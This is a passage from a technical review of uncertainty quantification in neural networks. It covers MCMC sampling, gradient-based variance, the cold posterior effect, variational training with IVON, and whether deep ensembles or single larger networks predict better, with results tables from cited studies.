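Using ten solutions brought every method closer to the reference, but calibration improved for only two of the four. Laplace with ten solutions was the closest of all but had the worst calibration in its column. Matching the distribution of weights more closely therefore does not guarantee better probabilities. The reference is also imperfect, because it reflects the weights that training tends to reach across 1,000 networks, and the posterior may give those weights different probabilities.

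### Markov chain sampling

MCMC makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. The simple version used for ice-sheet models proposes random changes, but in a network with millions of weights, nearly all such changes would worsen the fit. Samplers for neural networks instead follow the gradient towards better-fitting weights and add random pushes so that the chain doesn't settle at the best fit. Each saved set of weights defines a complete network, and the prediction is the average of these networks' outputs.

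An exact gradient requires a pass through all the training data at every step. A gradient from a small batch takes much less computation but is noisy. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) use that noise as the sampler's random push. The noise is stronger for some weights than for others, which distorts the samples, so they rescale the weights to even it out. On a ten-dimensional test distribution with a known answer, rescaling lowered their measure of bias from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.0001 for sampling with exact gradients.

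The rescaling treats each weight separately, so it cannot remove all of the bias. Sommer and colleagues also reject any step with an unusually large numerical error, roughly the worst 2%. Without this safeguard, sampling failed on modern networks.

In a position paper, *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that sampling has become practical. Once a chain starts from a well-trained network, they report, sampling takes about as long as the initial training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. They list these results:

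| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Log loss | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Log loss | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide image network | 73 million | Log loss | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

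The first two comparisons are with ensembles of separately trained networks, a stronger baseline than a single network. The improvement for Llama 3 came with a rise in its loss on English text, from 4.20 to 4.40.

When sampling takes as long as training, each chain needs about twice the computing time of training one network, so ten chains need about as much as training twenty networks. In the position paper's timing chart, one chain of 1,000 samples scored as well as 35 separately trained networks and took less time. But the chart is for a tiny network with 48 hidden units, so it is weak evidence about computing time for large models.

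The computation needed for prediction is a bigger obstacle. Sommer and Rügamer calculate that using a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as using an ordinary one, because each input has to pass through every saved copy. They recommend compressing the copies into a smaller set, but say the best way to do this is an open research problem.

They also concede that nobody can guarantee a chain has explored enough of the posterior. The standard check compares the weights in different chains, but the weights may differ only because the same function has its hidden units in a different order. Comparing predictions avoids that problem but can give better scores to chains that are too similar.

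For a model with 7 billion weights stored at four bytes each, the methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Storage, including the weights | What mainly sets the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Full Laplace | 98 exabytes | Curvature around one solution |
| Factored Laplace | About 60 gigabytes | Simplified curvature |
| Mean-field | 56 gigabytes | Balance between fit and prior |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28 gigabytes | Dropout rate and learned weights |
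| Training path with 20 copies | About 620 gigabytes | Learning rate and shape of the loss |
| Sampling with 1,000 copies | 28 terabytes | The posterior, if the chains explore enough of it |

### Uncertainty from a single gradient

Grünefeld and colleagues avoid both the matrix and the saved copies. For a small change in the weights, the change in a predicted probability is approximately the gradient g times the change in the weights. The variance of the prediction is therefore about

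gᵀ Σ g

where Σ is the covariance matrix. They assume that all weights are uncorrelated and equally uncertain, with variance σ². The formula then reduces to σ² times the sum of the squared gradient entries. If the gradient for two weights is (0.3, 0.4), the result is 0.25σ². Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified network.

The assumption may become more reasonable as networks grow, although it sounds crude. When weights greatly outnumber observations, the data constrain relatively few directions of weight space, and a prior with equal width in every direction determines the rest.

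Grünefeld and colleagues tested this on an artificial task, classifying points in concentric rings, using networks with 12 to about a million weights. For the smallest networks, the ranking of inputs by uncertainty agreed closely with the ranking from MCMC. Agreement fell at intermediate sizes, then recovered to a rank correlation of 0.87 at about a million weights. The recovery began roughly where weights started to outnumber training examples, which is also where the variance in linear regression peaks.

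MCMC took too much computation beyond a million weights, so mean-field variational inference served as the reference for networks of up to about 100 million. The rank correlation stayed above 0.96, while a correlation based on the actual values fell and recovered as before. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with MCMC. Mean-field inference also ignores correlations between weights, and if the widths of its curves drift towards a common prior, the two methods will agree partly because they make similar assumptions.

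The method did less well on regression problems, where the output is a number instead of a class. On a nonlinear regression problem, its rank correlation with MCMC was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace approximation.

Grünefeld and colleagues then applied it to four language models with between 1 billion and about 10 billion weights, and found it 46 to 107 times faster than methods that generate several answers. They measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one; chance would give 50%. The gradient score reached 55% on questions about common misconceptions and 52% on factual trivia. Adding an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty raised these figures to 63% and 61%. The result on trivia may be weak because a model can assign as high a probability to a wrong fact as to a right one, in which case small changes to its weights would not reveal the error.

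Nobody knows σ² for these models. The score can rank one model's answers from less to more uncertain, but it cannot provide an interval or compare the uncertainty of two models. A classifier trained to predict correctness from the scores of three models did no better than chance on the fourth.

### More weights, more stated uncertainty

Butter and colleagues tested how network size affects uncertainty estimates. They trained networks to generate simulated particle collisions that produce pairs of top quarks, using a bell curve as the probability distribution for each weight. The two networks, with 1.3 million and 6.4 million weights, differed only in the width of their layers. Each was trained on datasets ranging from 2,500 to 2.4 million collisions.

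With few collisions, the larger network had the larger uncertainty. At around 100,000 collisions, adding data reduced both networks' uncertainties at the same rate. Once the number of collisions reached the number of weights, both uncertainties departed slightly from the expected 1/√n scaling. Butter and colleagues suspect that the estimate also included other errors, which more data would not remove.

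They attribute the difference on small data to weights that the network does not need. Training can move the centre of such a weight's distribution to zero, but if the data provide little information about the weight, the distribution's width drifts back to that of the prior. Each random draw then gives the unneeded weight a new value, which disturbs the output. If 100 unneeded weights each add an independent disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total disturbance has a standard deviation of 1.0, and with 500 it is 2.2.

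A larger model's extra uncertainty can be justified, as it was for the farmer's parabola. But if this explanation is right, part of the extra uncertainty here came from the prior and the approximation, and that part is a poor measure of what the collisions left unknown. Researchers could measure an uncertainty for both networks, but when data were scarce, its size depended on the choice of layer width.

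### The distance to frontier language models

In these studies, the largest network whose weights were all sampled has 73 million weights, and the largest fitted with mean-field inference has 305 million. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 is about 110 times the size of the fully sampled network. Developers of the leading commercial language models generally do not publish their sizes, but a model with a trillion weights would be almost 14,000 times the size of the fully sampled network and about 3,300 times the size of the mean-field one. Storing a thousand sampled copies of it would take 4 petabytes. Researchers have run the gradient method on models with up to about 10 billion weights, but nobody has checked it against MCMC at anything near that size.

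Sommer and Rügamer accept that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners, and that its benefits for open-ended text are still unclear. But they argue that an organisation able to train a model on the scale of GPT-5 could also afford to store several copies. For everyone else, they suggest sampling a small part of the model and leaving the rest fixed.

The Llama 3 experiment put a probability distribution on only 2.7% of the weights. The resulting spread leaves out uncertainty about the other 97.3%, just as fixing eight of PSU3D's eleven parameters leaves out uncertainty about those eight.

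## When quantifying uncertainty makes predictions less accurate

In theory, averaging over a posterior should improve predictions. Suppose that, given the data, two weather models have posterior probabilities of 80% and 20%. The more probable model predicts a 90% chance of rain and the other predicts 40%, so the weighted average is 80%. If the posterior is right, the expected log loss is 0.50 for the average and 0.54 for the more probable model alone.

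The posterior is right only if the prior and the likelihood (the probability of the data given the parameters) are right. If a poor prior swapped the two posterior probabilities, the averaged forecast would be a 50% chance of rain. Its expected loss would be 0.69, worse than the 0.54 from a single model.

A crude approximation of the posterior can make predictions less accurate, even when the prior and likelihood are good. Accuracy can also fall because the model is trained with one loss to predict both the outcome and the size of the error. Quantifying uncertainty may also take computing power away from the main model. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a common belief that Bayesian learning has an inherent trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty. Experiments in 2020 seemed to support this belief.

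### Cold posteriors

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary training with MCMC sampling on small batches of data. ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, classified the CIFAR-10 photographs, and another network classified film reviews as positive or negative. Ordinary training of ResNet-20 took 200 passes through the data and reached 92.22% accuracy. The sampler made 1,500 passes and saved 27 networks, whose predictions the researchers averaged.

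They then varied the "temperature" T of the posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ p(w | D)^(1/T)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The standard posterior has T = 1. A lower temperature sharpens it, and T = 0.1 has the effect of counting every observation ten times. For the farmer's line, that would cut the standard error of the slope from 0.19 to about 0.06, as if there had been fifty harvests instead of five.

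On the photographs, the standard posterior predicted worse than the single ordinary network. Accuracy improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 the averaged networks beat the single one. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reran the code and reported accuracy of 87.5% at T = 1 and 91.1% at T = 0.1. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Calibration also improved at low temperatures, so the standard posterior's lower accuracy did not come with better probabilities.

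Wenzel and colleagues looked for the cause in the sampler, the likelihood and the prior. They tested the sampler on artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 is guaranteed in theory to be best on average. The sampler performed best at T = 1 and agreed closely with a more exact method. Changing the batch size made little difference. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a network with weights drawn from it typically put almost all images into the same few classes. But changing the prior's width did not remove the effect.

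In simple networks, the best temperature fell as the researchers added layers or units, so the standard posterior became a worse choice as the networks grew more complex.

### Sampling on 512 chips

Izmailov and colleagues challenged these results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that moves the weights like a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior. HMC uses all the training data at every step and rejects some moves to correct for numerical error. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 specialised AI chips. The researchers saved 720 networks, using as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, or 120,000 times as much as their ordinary training. They recommend HMC only as a reference for judging faster methods.

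They tested every method at T = 1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and on versions corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage:

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Simple small-batch sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% |
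| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On clean images, the standard posterior was the most accurate. But the single network here was far less accurate than Wenzel's ordinary network, which reached 92.22%. One reason is that Izmailov and colleagues did not use data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images. They also used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images and a slightly different network, so the comparison is rough. Still, 60 million passes without augmentation gave lower accuracy than 200 passes with it.

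### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect largely to augmentation. They ran Wenzel's small-batch sampler with and without it:

| | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |

With augmentation, the network trains on many altered copies of each photograph, but the formula for the posterior still counts the photograph once. Lowering the temperature gives each photograph more weight. Nobody knows the right weight, because ten altered copies contain more information than one photograph but less than ten different photographs.

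The two groups disagree about what happens without data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues removed it, along with another technique that complicates the likelihood, and concluded that the effect remained, though they called the experiment "slightly inconclusive". Izmailov and colleagues read the same results as showing that T = 1 was close to the best temperature.

Data augmentation cannot explain the original result on film reviews, because neither group used it there. On that task, Wenzel's published code with its default settings reached 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with 81% in the original paper. HMC also gave its best accuracy and log loss at T = 1. The original result may therefore have depended on the sampler's settings.

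### Why HMC did badly on corrupted images

HMC was 6 percentage points less accurate on corrupted images than the 50 separately trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues explain that each network sampled by HMC fits the data less well than an ordinarily trained one. Averaging the networks' predictions makes up for this on clean images but not on corrupted ones. On pictures of handwritten digits with heavy noise added, an ordinary network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC sample only about 20%. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap.

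A closer approximation of the posterior did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. Two small-batch samplers came closer to HMC's predictions on these images than the simplest one did, but were less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that when Bayesian methods do well on corrupted images, it may be because they approximate the posterior poorly. A plausible explanation is that clean photographs do not determine how the weights should respond to noise, so the prior determines it instead.

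HMC was nevertheless slightly better than the 50 networks at recognising images from other collections as unfamiliar. For photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.88 and the networks scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A method can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs well and still be inaccurate on damaged versions of familiar ones.

### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) gives a more general explanation. A wrong prior or likelihood causes the cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it gives too much weight to parameters that fit the data poorly.

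For example, suppose the farmer assumed that harvests scatter by 2 tonnes around the line, when they actually scatter by about 0.6. The standard error of the slope would be 0.63 instead of 0.19. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.1 would reduce it to 0.20, the same as if the farmer had assumed a scatter of 0.63 tonnes. The lower temperature would therefore correct a mistake in the likelihood. If the farmer had assumed the right scatter, the same temperature would make the farmer overconfident.

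Zhang shows that a sharpened posterior is also a standard posterior for a different combination of prior and likelihood. On this view, tuning the temperature is a way of choosing a better model. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier argument that a simple change to the likelihood alone would be enough.

### Crude approximations and the Llama 3 test

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) compared several approximations on the film reviews in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, using a network with 2.7 million weights. Lowering the temperature helped a lot with the Laplace approximation and variational inference, which both used an independent bell curve for each weight, but only slightly with samplers. They conclude that the effect comes more from crude approximations than from Bayesian learning itself. The evidence comes from one network and one task, but it fits the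 HMC result for film reviews.

Duffield and colleagues also ran the Llama 3 experiment that Sommer and Rügamer cite. They fine-tuned the model's last attention layer on science textbooks, once in the ordinary way and once as an ensemble of ten sampled versions. They then removed the last word from each of 100 scientific statements and asked the models to supply it. They repeated the test with the statements translated into Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks, and measured how well each model's uncertainty separated the two languages.

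| Model | Measure of uncertainty | Detection of Samoan | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | Total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ensemble of ten | Total | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ensemble of ten | Epistemic | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Two thirds of the improvement in detection came from using the ensemble and the rest from measuring only its epistemic uncertainty. The rise in English loss means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct word fell from 1.5% to 1.2%. The ensemble thus lost about two fifths of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

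The experiment does not show whether this loss was necessary. Duffield and colleagues did not compare the sampled ensemble with ten versions fine-tuned in the ordinary way, which might have detected Samoan just as well without the higher loss. Samoan is also an easy test, since simple software can tell it from English. Detecting an English question on an unfamiliar subject would be harder and more useful.

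### Learning a mean and a variance together

A network that predicts a number can also predict its own error. For each input it gives a mean m and a variance v, and the usual loss for an outcome y is

½ ln v + (y − m)² / (2v)

The slope of this loss with respect to the mean is (m − y)/v, so examples with a large variance have less influence on the mean. This is sensible if their outcomes really are noisy. But early in training, a network also makes large errors where it has not yet learned the pattern. It can lower the loss on those examples by raising the variance, which reduces their influence on the mean, so it may not learn the pattern.

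Suppose the network misses by 0.1 on easy examples and by 2 on hard ones, and the variance has adjusted to the square of each miss:

| Training loss | Influence of an easy example | Influence of a hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (halved), mean only | 0.1 | 2 |
| Mean and variance together | 10 | 0.5 |
| Mean and variance, repaired with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A hard example has 20 times the influence of an easy one when the network is trained with squared error, but only one-twentieth the influence when the network also learns the variance.

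Seitzer and colleagues (2022) proposed the fix in the last row, which multiplies each example's loss by v^β and treats that factor as a constant when calculating gradients. With β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and with β = 1 the mean is trained exactly as it would be with squared error. Another solution is to train the mean first, then hold it fixed while fitting the variance, so that this step cannot make the mean less accurate.

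*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for comparing uncertainty methods, reports signs of this loss of accuracy in small networks with 50 hidden units. When a network predicting the strength of concrete had to give a variance as well as a mean, its root-mean-square error rose by 8%, from 5.28 to 5.69. An ensemble of five such networks did little better, with an error of 5.67. For Boston house prices, the root-mean-square error rose by 4% but the average absolute error fell by 10%, so the loss of accuracy depends on the data and the measure of error. Lafage and colleagues suggest that learning the mean and variance together may have made the predicted mean less accurate, but they did not include the fix for this in their test.

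### Variational training without a loss of accuracy

Shen and colleagues trained large networks with an independent bell curve for each weight and lost no accuracy. Like the usual variational method, their optimiser, IVON, draws a set of weights at each training step. It uses the gradient at that point to estimate how sharply the loss curves in the direction of each weight:

curvature ≈ gradient × (drawn weight − centre) / variance

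A running average of these estimates determines the step size and, as in the Laplace approximation, the width of the bell curve. AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, uses a similar running average to set its step sizes, so training with IVON takes almost no extra computation.

The largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 773 million weights, about two and a half times as many as Kim's image model. Shen and colleagues trained it from scratch on 49 billion word pieces and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the log loss.

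| Weights in GPT-2 | Perplexity with AdamW | Perplexity with IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

IVON's advantage did not shrink as the number of weights grew. However, the researchers tuned IVON's settings on a smaller model and took AdamW's from earlier work, which may have favoured IVON. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) also reports nearly equal running times and slightly better accuracy for IVON on GPT-2 and an image classifier, but does not compare the two optimizers on today's much larger models.

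A test on CIFAR-10 suggests that earlier losses in accuracy came partly from the training procedure. IVON and an older variational method both describe the posterior with independent bell curves, but IVON reached an accuracy of 92.7% and the older method reached 91.1%, compared with 91.9% for ordinary gradient descent. The choice of distribution alone therefore cannot explain the older method's lower accuracy.

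Good calibration still took extra computation at prediction time. These are the results for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 26 million weights, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Training method | Network runs per prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 1 | 76.6% | 3.8% |
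| IVON, centres of the bell curves | 1 | 77.3% | 3.5% |
| IVON, average of 64 draws | 64 | 77.5% | 2.2% |

The 64 draws added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy but cut the calibration error by more than a third. The draws helped even more with a ResNet-18 trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. Its calibration error was 15.2% with the centres alone, 11.3% with ordinary gradient descent and 2.1% with 64 draws. Shen and colleagues believe the extra computation for these draws will be difficult to avoid. They also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising the training of image networks.

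### What the extra computing buys

Lafage and colleagues compared methods on several tasks, including labelling every pixel in synthetic street scenes. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where higher is better. The computing figures come from a separate test on time series, with the same number of ensemble members and dropout runs.

| Method | Overlap | Calibration error | Computation per prediction |
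|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.6% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 68.8% | 1.5% | 10 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members sharing most weights | 64.9% | 2.7% | 4 |
| MIMO, four subnetworks inside one network | 71.0% | 0.4% | About 1 |
| Packed-Ensembles, four smaller networks | 71.9% | 1.9% | About 1 |
| Four separate networks | 74.9% | 1.6% | 4 |

Dropout and BatchEnsemble took several times as much computation as a single network and were less accurate and less well calibrated, though they were better at detecting unfamiliar objects. Combining four separate networks gave the highest accuracy but three times the calibration error of a single network. Lafage and colleagues blame data augmentation for the poor calibration.

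Results on other tasks were mixed. On ImageNet, a vision transformer had an accuracy of 80.7% alone and 82.2% as an ensemble of three. Packed-Ensembles, which divides roughly one network's computation among its members, reached only 79.2%. In the time-series test, variational inference with 16 draws took 16 times as much computation as one network and was more accurate on four of the eight datasets, less accurate on three and equal on one. Some of these datasets have only a few dozen test cases, so small differences may be due to chance.

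None of these comparisons shows how accurate one larger network would have been with the same computing power. Four separate networks beat one network of the same size by 3.4 percentage points on the street scenes, but they also had four times the computing power.

### Which losses are avoidable

Accuracy losses from crude approximations and from learning a mean and a variance together seem largely avoidable. IVON and two-stage training avoid them without making the network smaller.

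A poor prior or likelihood is harder to correct. A modeller can try several temperatures and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data, but that temperature may be wrong for other kinds of input. Without data augmentation, a temperature of T = 1 worked well on clean photographs and badly on corrupted ones. Izmailov and colleagues leave including augmentation properly in the posterior to future research.

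Any method that needs several networks or several runs takes more computing, but developers can use one without making their predictions less accurate. For instance, they could use the ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 to write text and the ensemble only to flag unfamiliar inputs. The English loss would stay at 4.20 and the detection score at 0.95, but they would have to train and run eleven versions of the fine-tuned layer instead of one. This arrangement suits warnings better than intervals, because the spread of the ensemble's predictions may not match the errors of the model that writes the text.

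## One large network or several smaller ones

A developer with enough computing power to train four separate networks, as in the street-scene test, could instead train one four times as large. Researchers disagree about which option predicts better and whether an ensemble provides any information about its own errors that the larger network cannot.

### How a deep ensemble works

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several networks of the same design on the same full dataset. The developer gives each network different random starting weights and a different random order of examples, so each ends up at a different solution. To make a prediction, the developer runs the input through every network and averages their probabilities.

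The computing and memory that a deep ensemble needs grow in proportion to its number of members, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains. Each member needs its own training run, stored weights and pass for each prediction, whereas a weather ensemble that varies the noise can add members without training another network.

In the method's original experiments, five members did much better than one, and going beyond ten helped little. Averaging S members gives roughly 1 − 1/S of the gain from an unlimited ensemble, which is 50% for two members, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

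Trained on the same data, S networks with N parameters each need about as much computing and memory as one network with S × N parameters. The larger network can learn patterns too complicated for the small ones, but an ensemble of the small networks averages out mistakes that its members don't share.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, kept the total number of parameters constant and divided them among different numbers of networks. One wide network sorted photographs into 100 classes with 80.6% accuracy, while sixteen thinner networks together reached 82.5%. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports that splitting the parameters also helped at budgets smaller than the standard one, and that a few medium-sized networks were only moderately slower than a single wide one.

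In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement between an ensemble's members provides information that a single network lacks. Like the entropy-based split, their method separated disagreement from the members' average uncertainty, but it measured uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

For example, if one network gives a 90% chance of a cat and another gives 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. The averaged prediction of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42, so disagreement contributes the remaining 0.08.

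The predictions of each ensemble's members differed more on unfamiliar images, as in earlier studies. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the predictions differed by almost the same amount on both. The researchers also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that was about equally accurate. Both improved on a single small network, largely on the same images.

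These findings are compatible. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of equal accuracy, so their result doesn't show which needs fewer parameters. It does suggest that for image classifiers, an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are no better than those of an equally accurate single network.

### When training text runs short

Developers usually train larger language models on more text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to train models when text is limited but computing power is not. They used only 200 million word pieces, which is enough for a network with 10 million parameters by a common rule of 20 word pieces per parameter. They trained networks with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

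With standard settings, the largest network overfitted and did worse than one with 600 million parameters. Kim and colleagues fixed this by making weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, up to about 30 times as strong as usual. The loss then fell steadily with size:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large network would therefore have a loss of 3.43. For ensembles of networks with 300 million parameters each, the limit was 3.34, and the excess above it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/S. Those two results imply the following losses:

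| Total parameters | One network | Networks of 300 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| 2.4 billion | 3.45 | 3.37 |
| No limit | 3.43 | 3.34 |

In the experiments, three small networks already beat the estimated limit for a single network by 0.09. That limit is an extrapolation, but it varied by at most 0.02 when the researchers repeated the training.

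Kim and colleagues point to a theory in which any one of several features of the data is enough to classify most examples. A single network tends to learn only one of these features, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Consistent with this theory, the members of the best ensembles overfitted more than the best single network. Choosing the settings for the ensemble lowered its limit further, to 3.27.

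They also trained a single network with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and needed only one pass per prediction. But a single network doesn't provide the disagreement among ensemble members that can be used to estimate uncertainty.

### Visible and invisible uncertainty

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of a language model's epistemic uncertainty an ensemble reveals. Part of the model's log loss is irreducible, because even a perfect predictor could not always guess the next word. If the model is calibrated, the rest of the loss is epistemic uncertainty, which here means information in the preceding text that the model fails to use. Language models seem close to calibrated, since recalibrating 45 public models lowered their loss by less than 0.34%,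 although a better correction might have lowered it more.

The epistemic part can be split again:

average loss of members − irreducible loss = (average loss of members − loss of ensemble) + (loss of ensemble − irreducible loss)

The first term on the right is the spread, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call visible uncertainty. The second is invisible uncertainty, which includes every error the members share, such as errors that occur because every member is too small.

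Suppose one network gives "rain" an 80% chance of being the next word and "snow" 20%, while another gives 40% and 60%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly combine such predictions with a geometric mean, which gives 62% and 38% after rescaling.

| Next word | Average loss of members | Loss of ensemble | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.570 | 0.478 | 0.092 |
| Snow | 1.060 | 0.968 | 0.092 |

The spread between the two networks' predictions is the same whichever word comes next, so anyone can calculate it without knowing that word. But if the true chance of "rain" were 95%, the spread would not show how far off both networks were.

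The Pythia models with 405 million parameters had an average loss of 0.588 nats (units of natural-log loss) per byte of text, and an ensemble of eight had a loss of 0.562. Subtracting the irreducible loss of 0.334 from the models' average loss gives their epistemic uncertainty, 0.254. Even a very large ensemble would reveal only about 12% of that uncertainty.

### How the two parts shrink with size

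Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models, using web pages from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen the text in training. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi each include designs trained several times from different random starts. The Qwen pairs were similar-sized models from two successive generations, so they differed in more than their random starts. The models in the largest pair, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, had 671 billion parameters each. The researchers also trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time.

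In each family, both parts of the uncertainty fell approximately as a power of the number of parameters, N:

spread = c × N^(−γ)

invisible uncertainty = A × N^(−α)

| Family | Parameters per network | Spread exponent γ | Invisible exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 |
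| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Making a network ten times as large therefore lowers the spread by 17% to 37% and the invisible part by 32% to 53%. Because the invisible part falls faster, the visible share grows, from 9% in the smallest Delphi model to 14% in the largest. The exponents are rough estimates, however. Pythia's spread exponent drops from 0.20 to 0.14 when the fit includes two smaller sizes.

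More training data hardly changed the spread of the character models once they had been trained on about 25 bytes per parameter. Classical large-sample theory predicts that the spread would keep shrinking, because it behaves much like a variance. Adding preceding text beyond the first few words also made little difference. The spread fell most slowly on words that were hard to predict, which may explain why it shrinks so slowly overall.

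Researchers can measure the spread directly, but the visible share also depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider values between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte plausible. For a trillion-parameter model, that range gives a visible share of 12% to 23% on the Pythia trend and 17% to 42% on the Qwen trend. If the irreducible loss were zero, the visible share of the public models would shrink with size instead of growing.

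### Where two networks would overtake one

Since the spread is exactly what an ensemble gains over its average member, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues can predict when S networks will beat one network S times as large. With the same training data, this happens when

(1 − 1/S) × c × N^(−γ) > a × (1 − S^(−α)) × N^(−α)

The left side is the gain from averaging, and the right side is the gain from enlarging a single network. The parameters a and α describe how a single network's loss falls with size. If α is larger than γ, the right side shrinks faster, so the ensemble has the lower loss beyond some size.

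For Pythia, c is 0.0270 and γ is 0.138, with N in billions. Fitting the published losses of five Pythia sizes, with an irreducible loss of 0.334, gives values of about 0.208 for a and 0.247 for α. The gains for S = 2, in nats per byte, are then:

| Parameters per member | Gain from a second network | Gain from doubling one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 0.0153 | 0.0408 |
| 10 billion | 0.0098 | 0.0185 |
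| 1 trillion | 0.0052 | 0.0059 |
| 3.3 trillion | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 10 trillion | 0.0038 | 0.0034 |

Two Pythia networks would therefore overtake one at about 3.3 trillion parameters each, roughly 8,000 times the size of the largest network in the fit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a range of 2.9 trillion to 1.6 quadrillion, depending on the irreducible loss, but that range leaves out other errors in the fit. All the Pythia networks were trained on the same 300 billion word pieces, so at the crossover each network would have less than a tenth of a word piece per parameter. It is doubtful that a trend from networks with far more data per parameter would still hold.

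Giving both options the same total training compute may be a fairer comparison, because the single network can then also train on more text. On this basis, the crossover for DataDecide falls between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member.

Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested had a higher loss than the larger single network. An ensemble of three 6.5-million-parameter character models had a loss of 0.918, compared with 0.859 for a single 21-million-parameter model trained on the same text. An ensemble of three 51-million-parameter models had a loss of 0.795, compared with 0.764 for a single 170-million-parameter model, a gap about half as large.

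In one exception, an ensemble of two DataDecide networks with 371 million parameters each beat a single network with 759 million, trained on the same amount of text, by 0.0056. But the larger network came from an earlier point in its training schedule, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The pair only tied with a 598-million-parameter network that was trained on more text and used the same total compute as the pair. Many ensembles also won on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, where their members disagreed much more.

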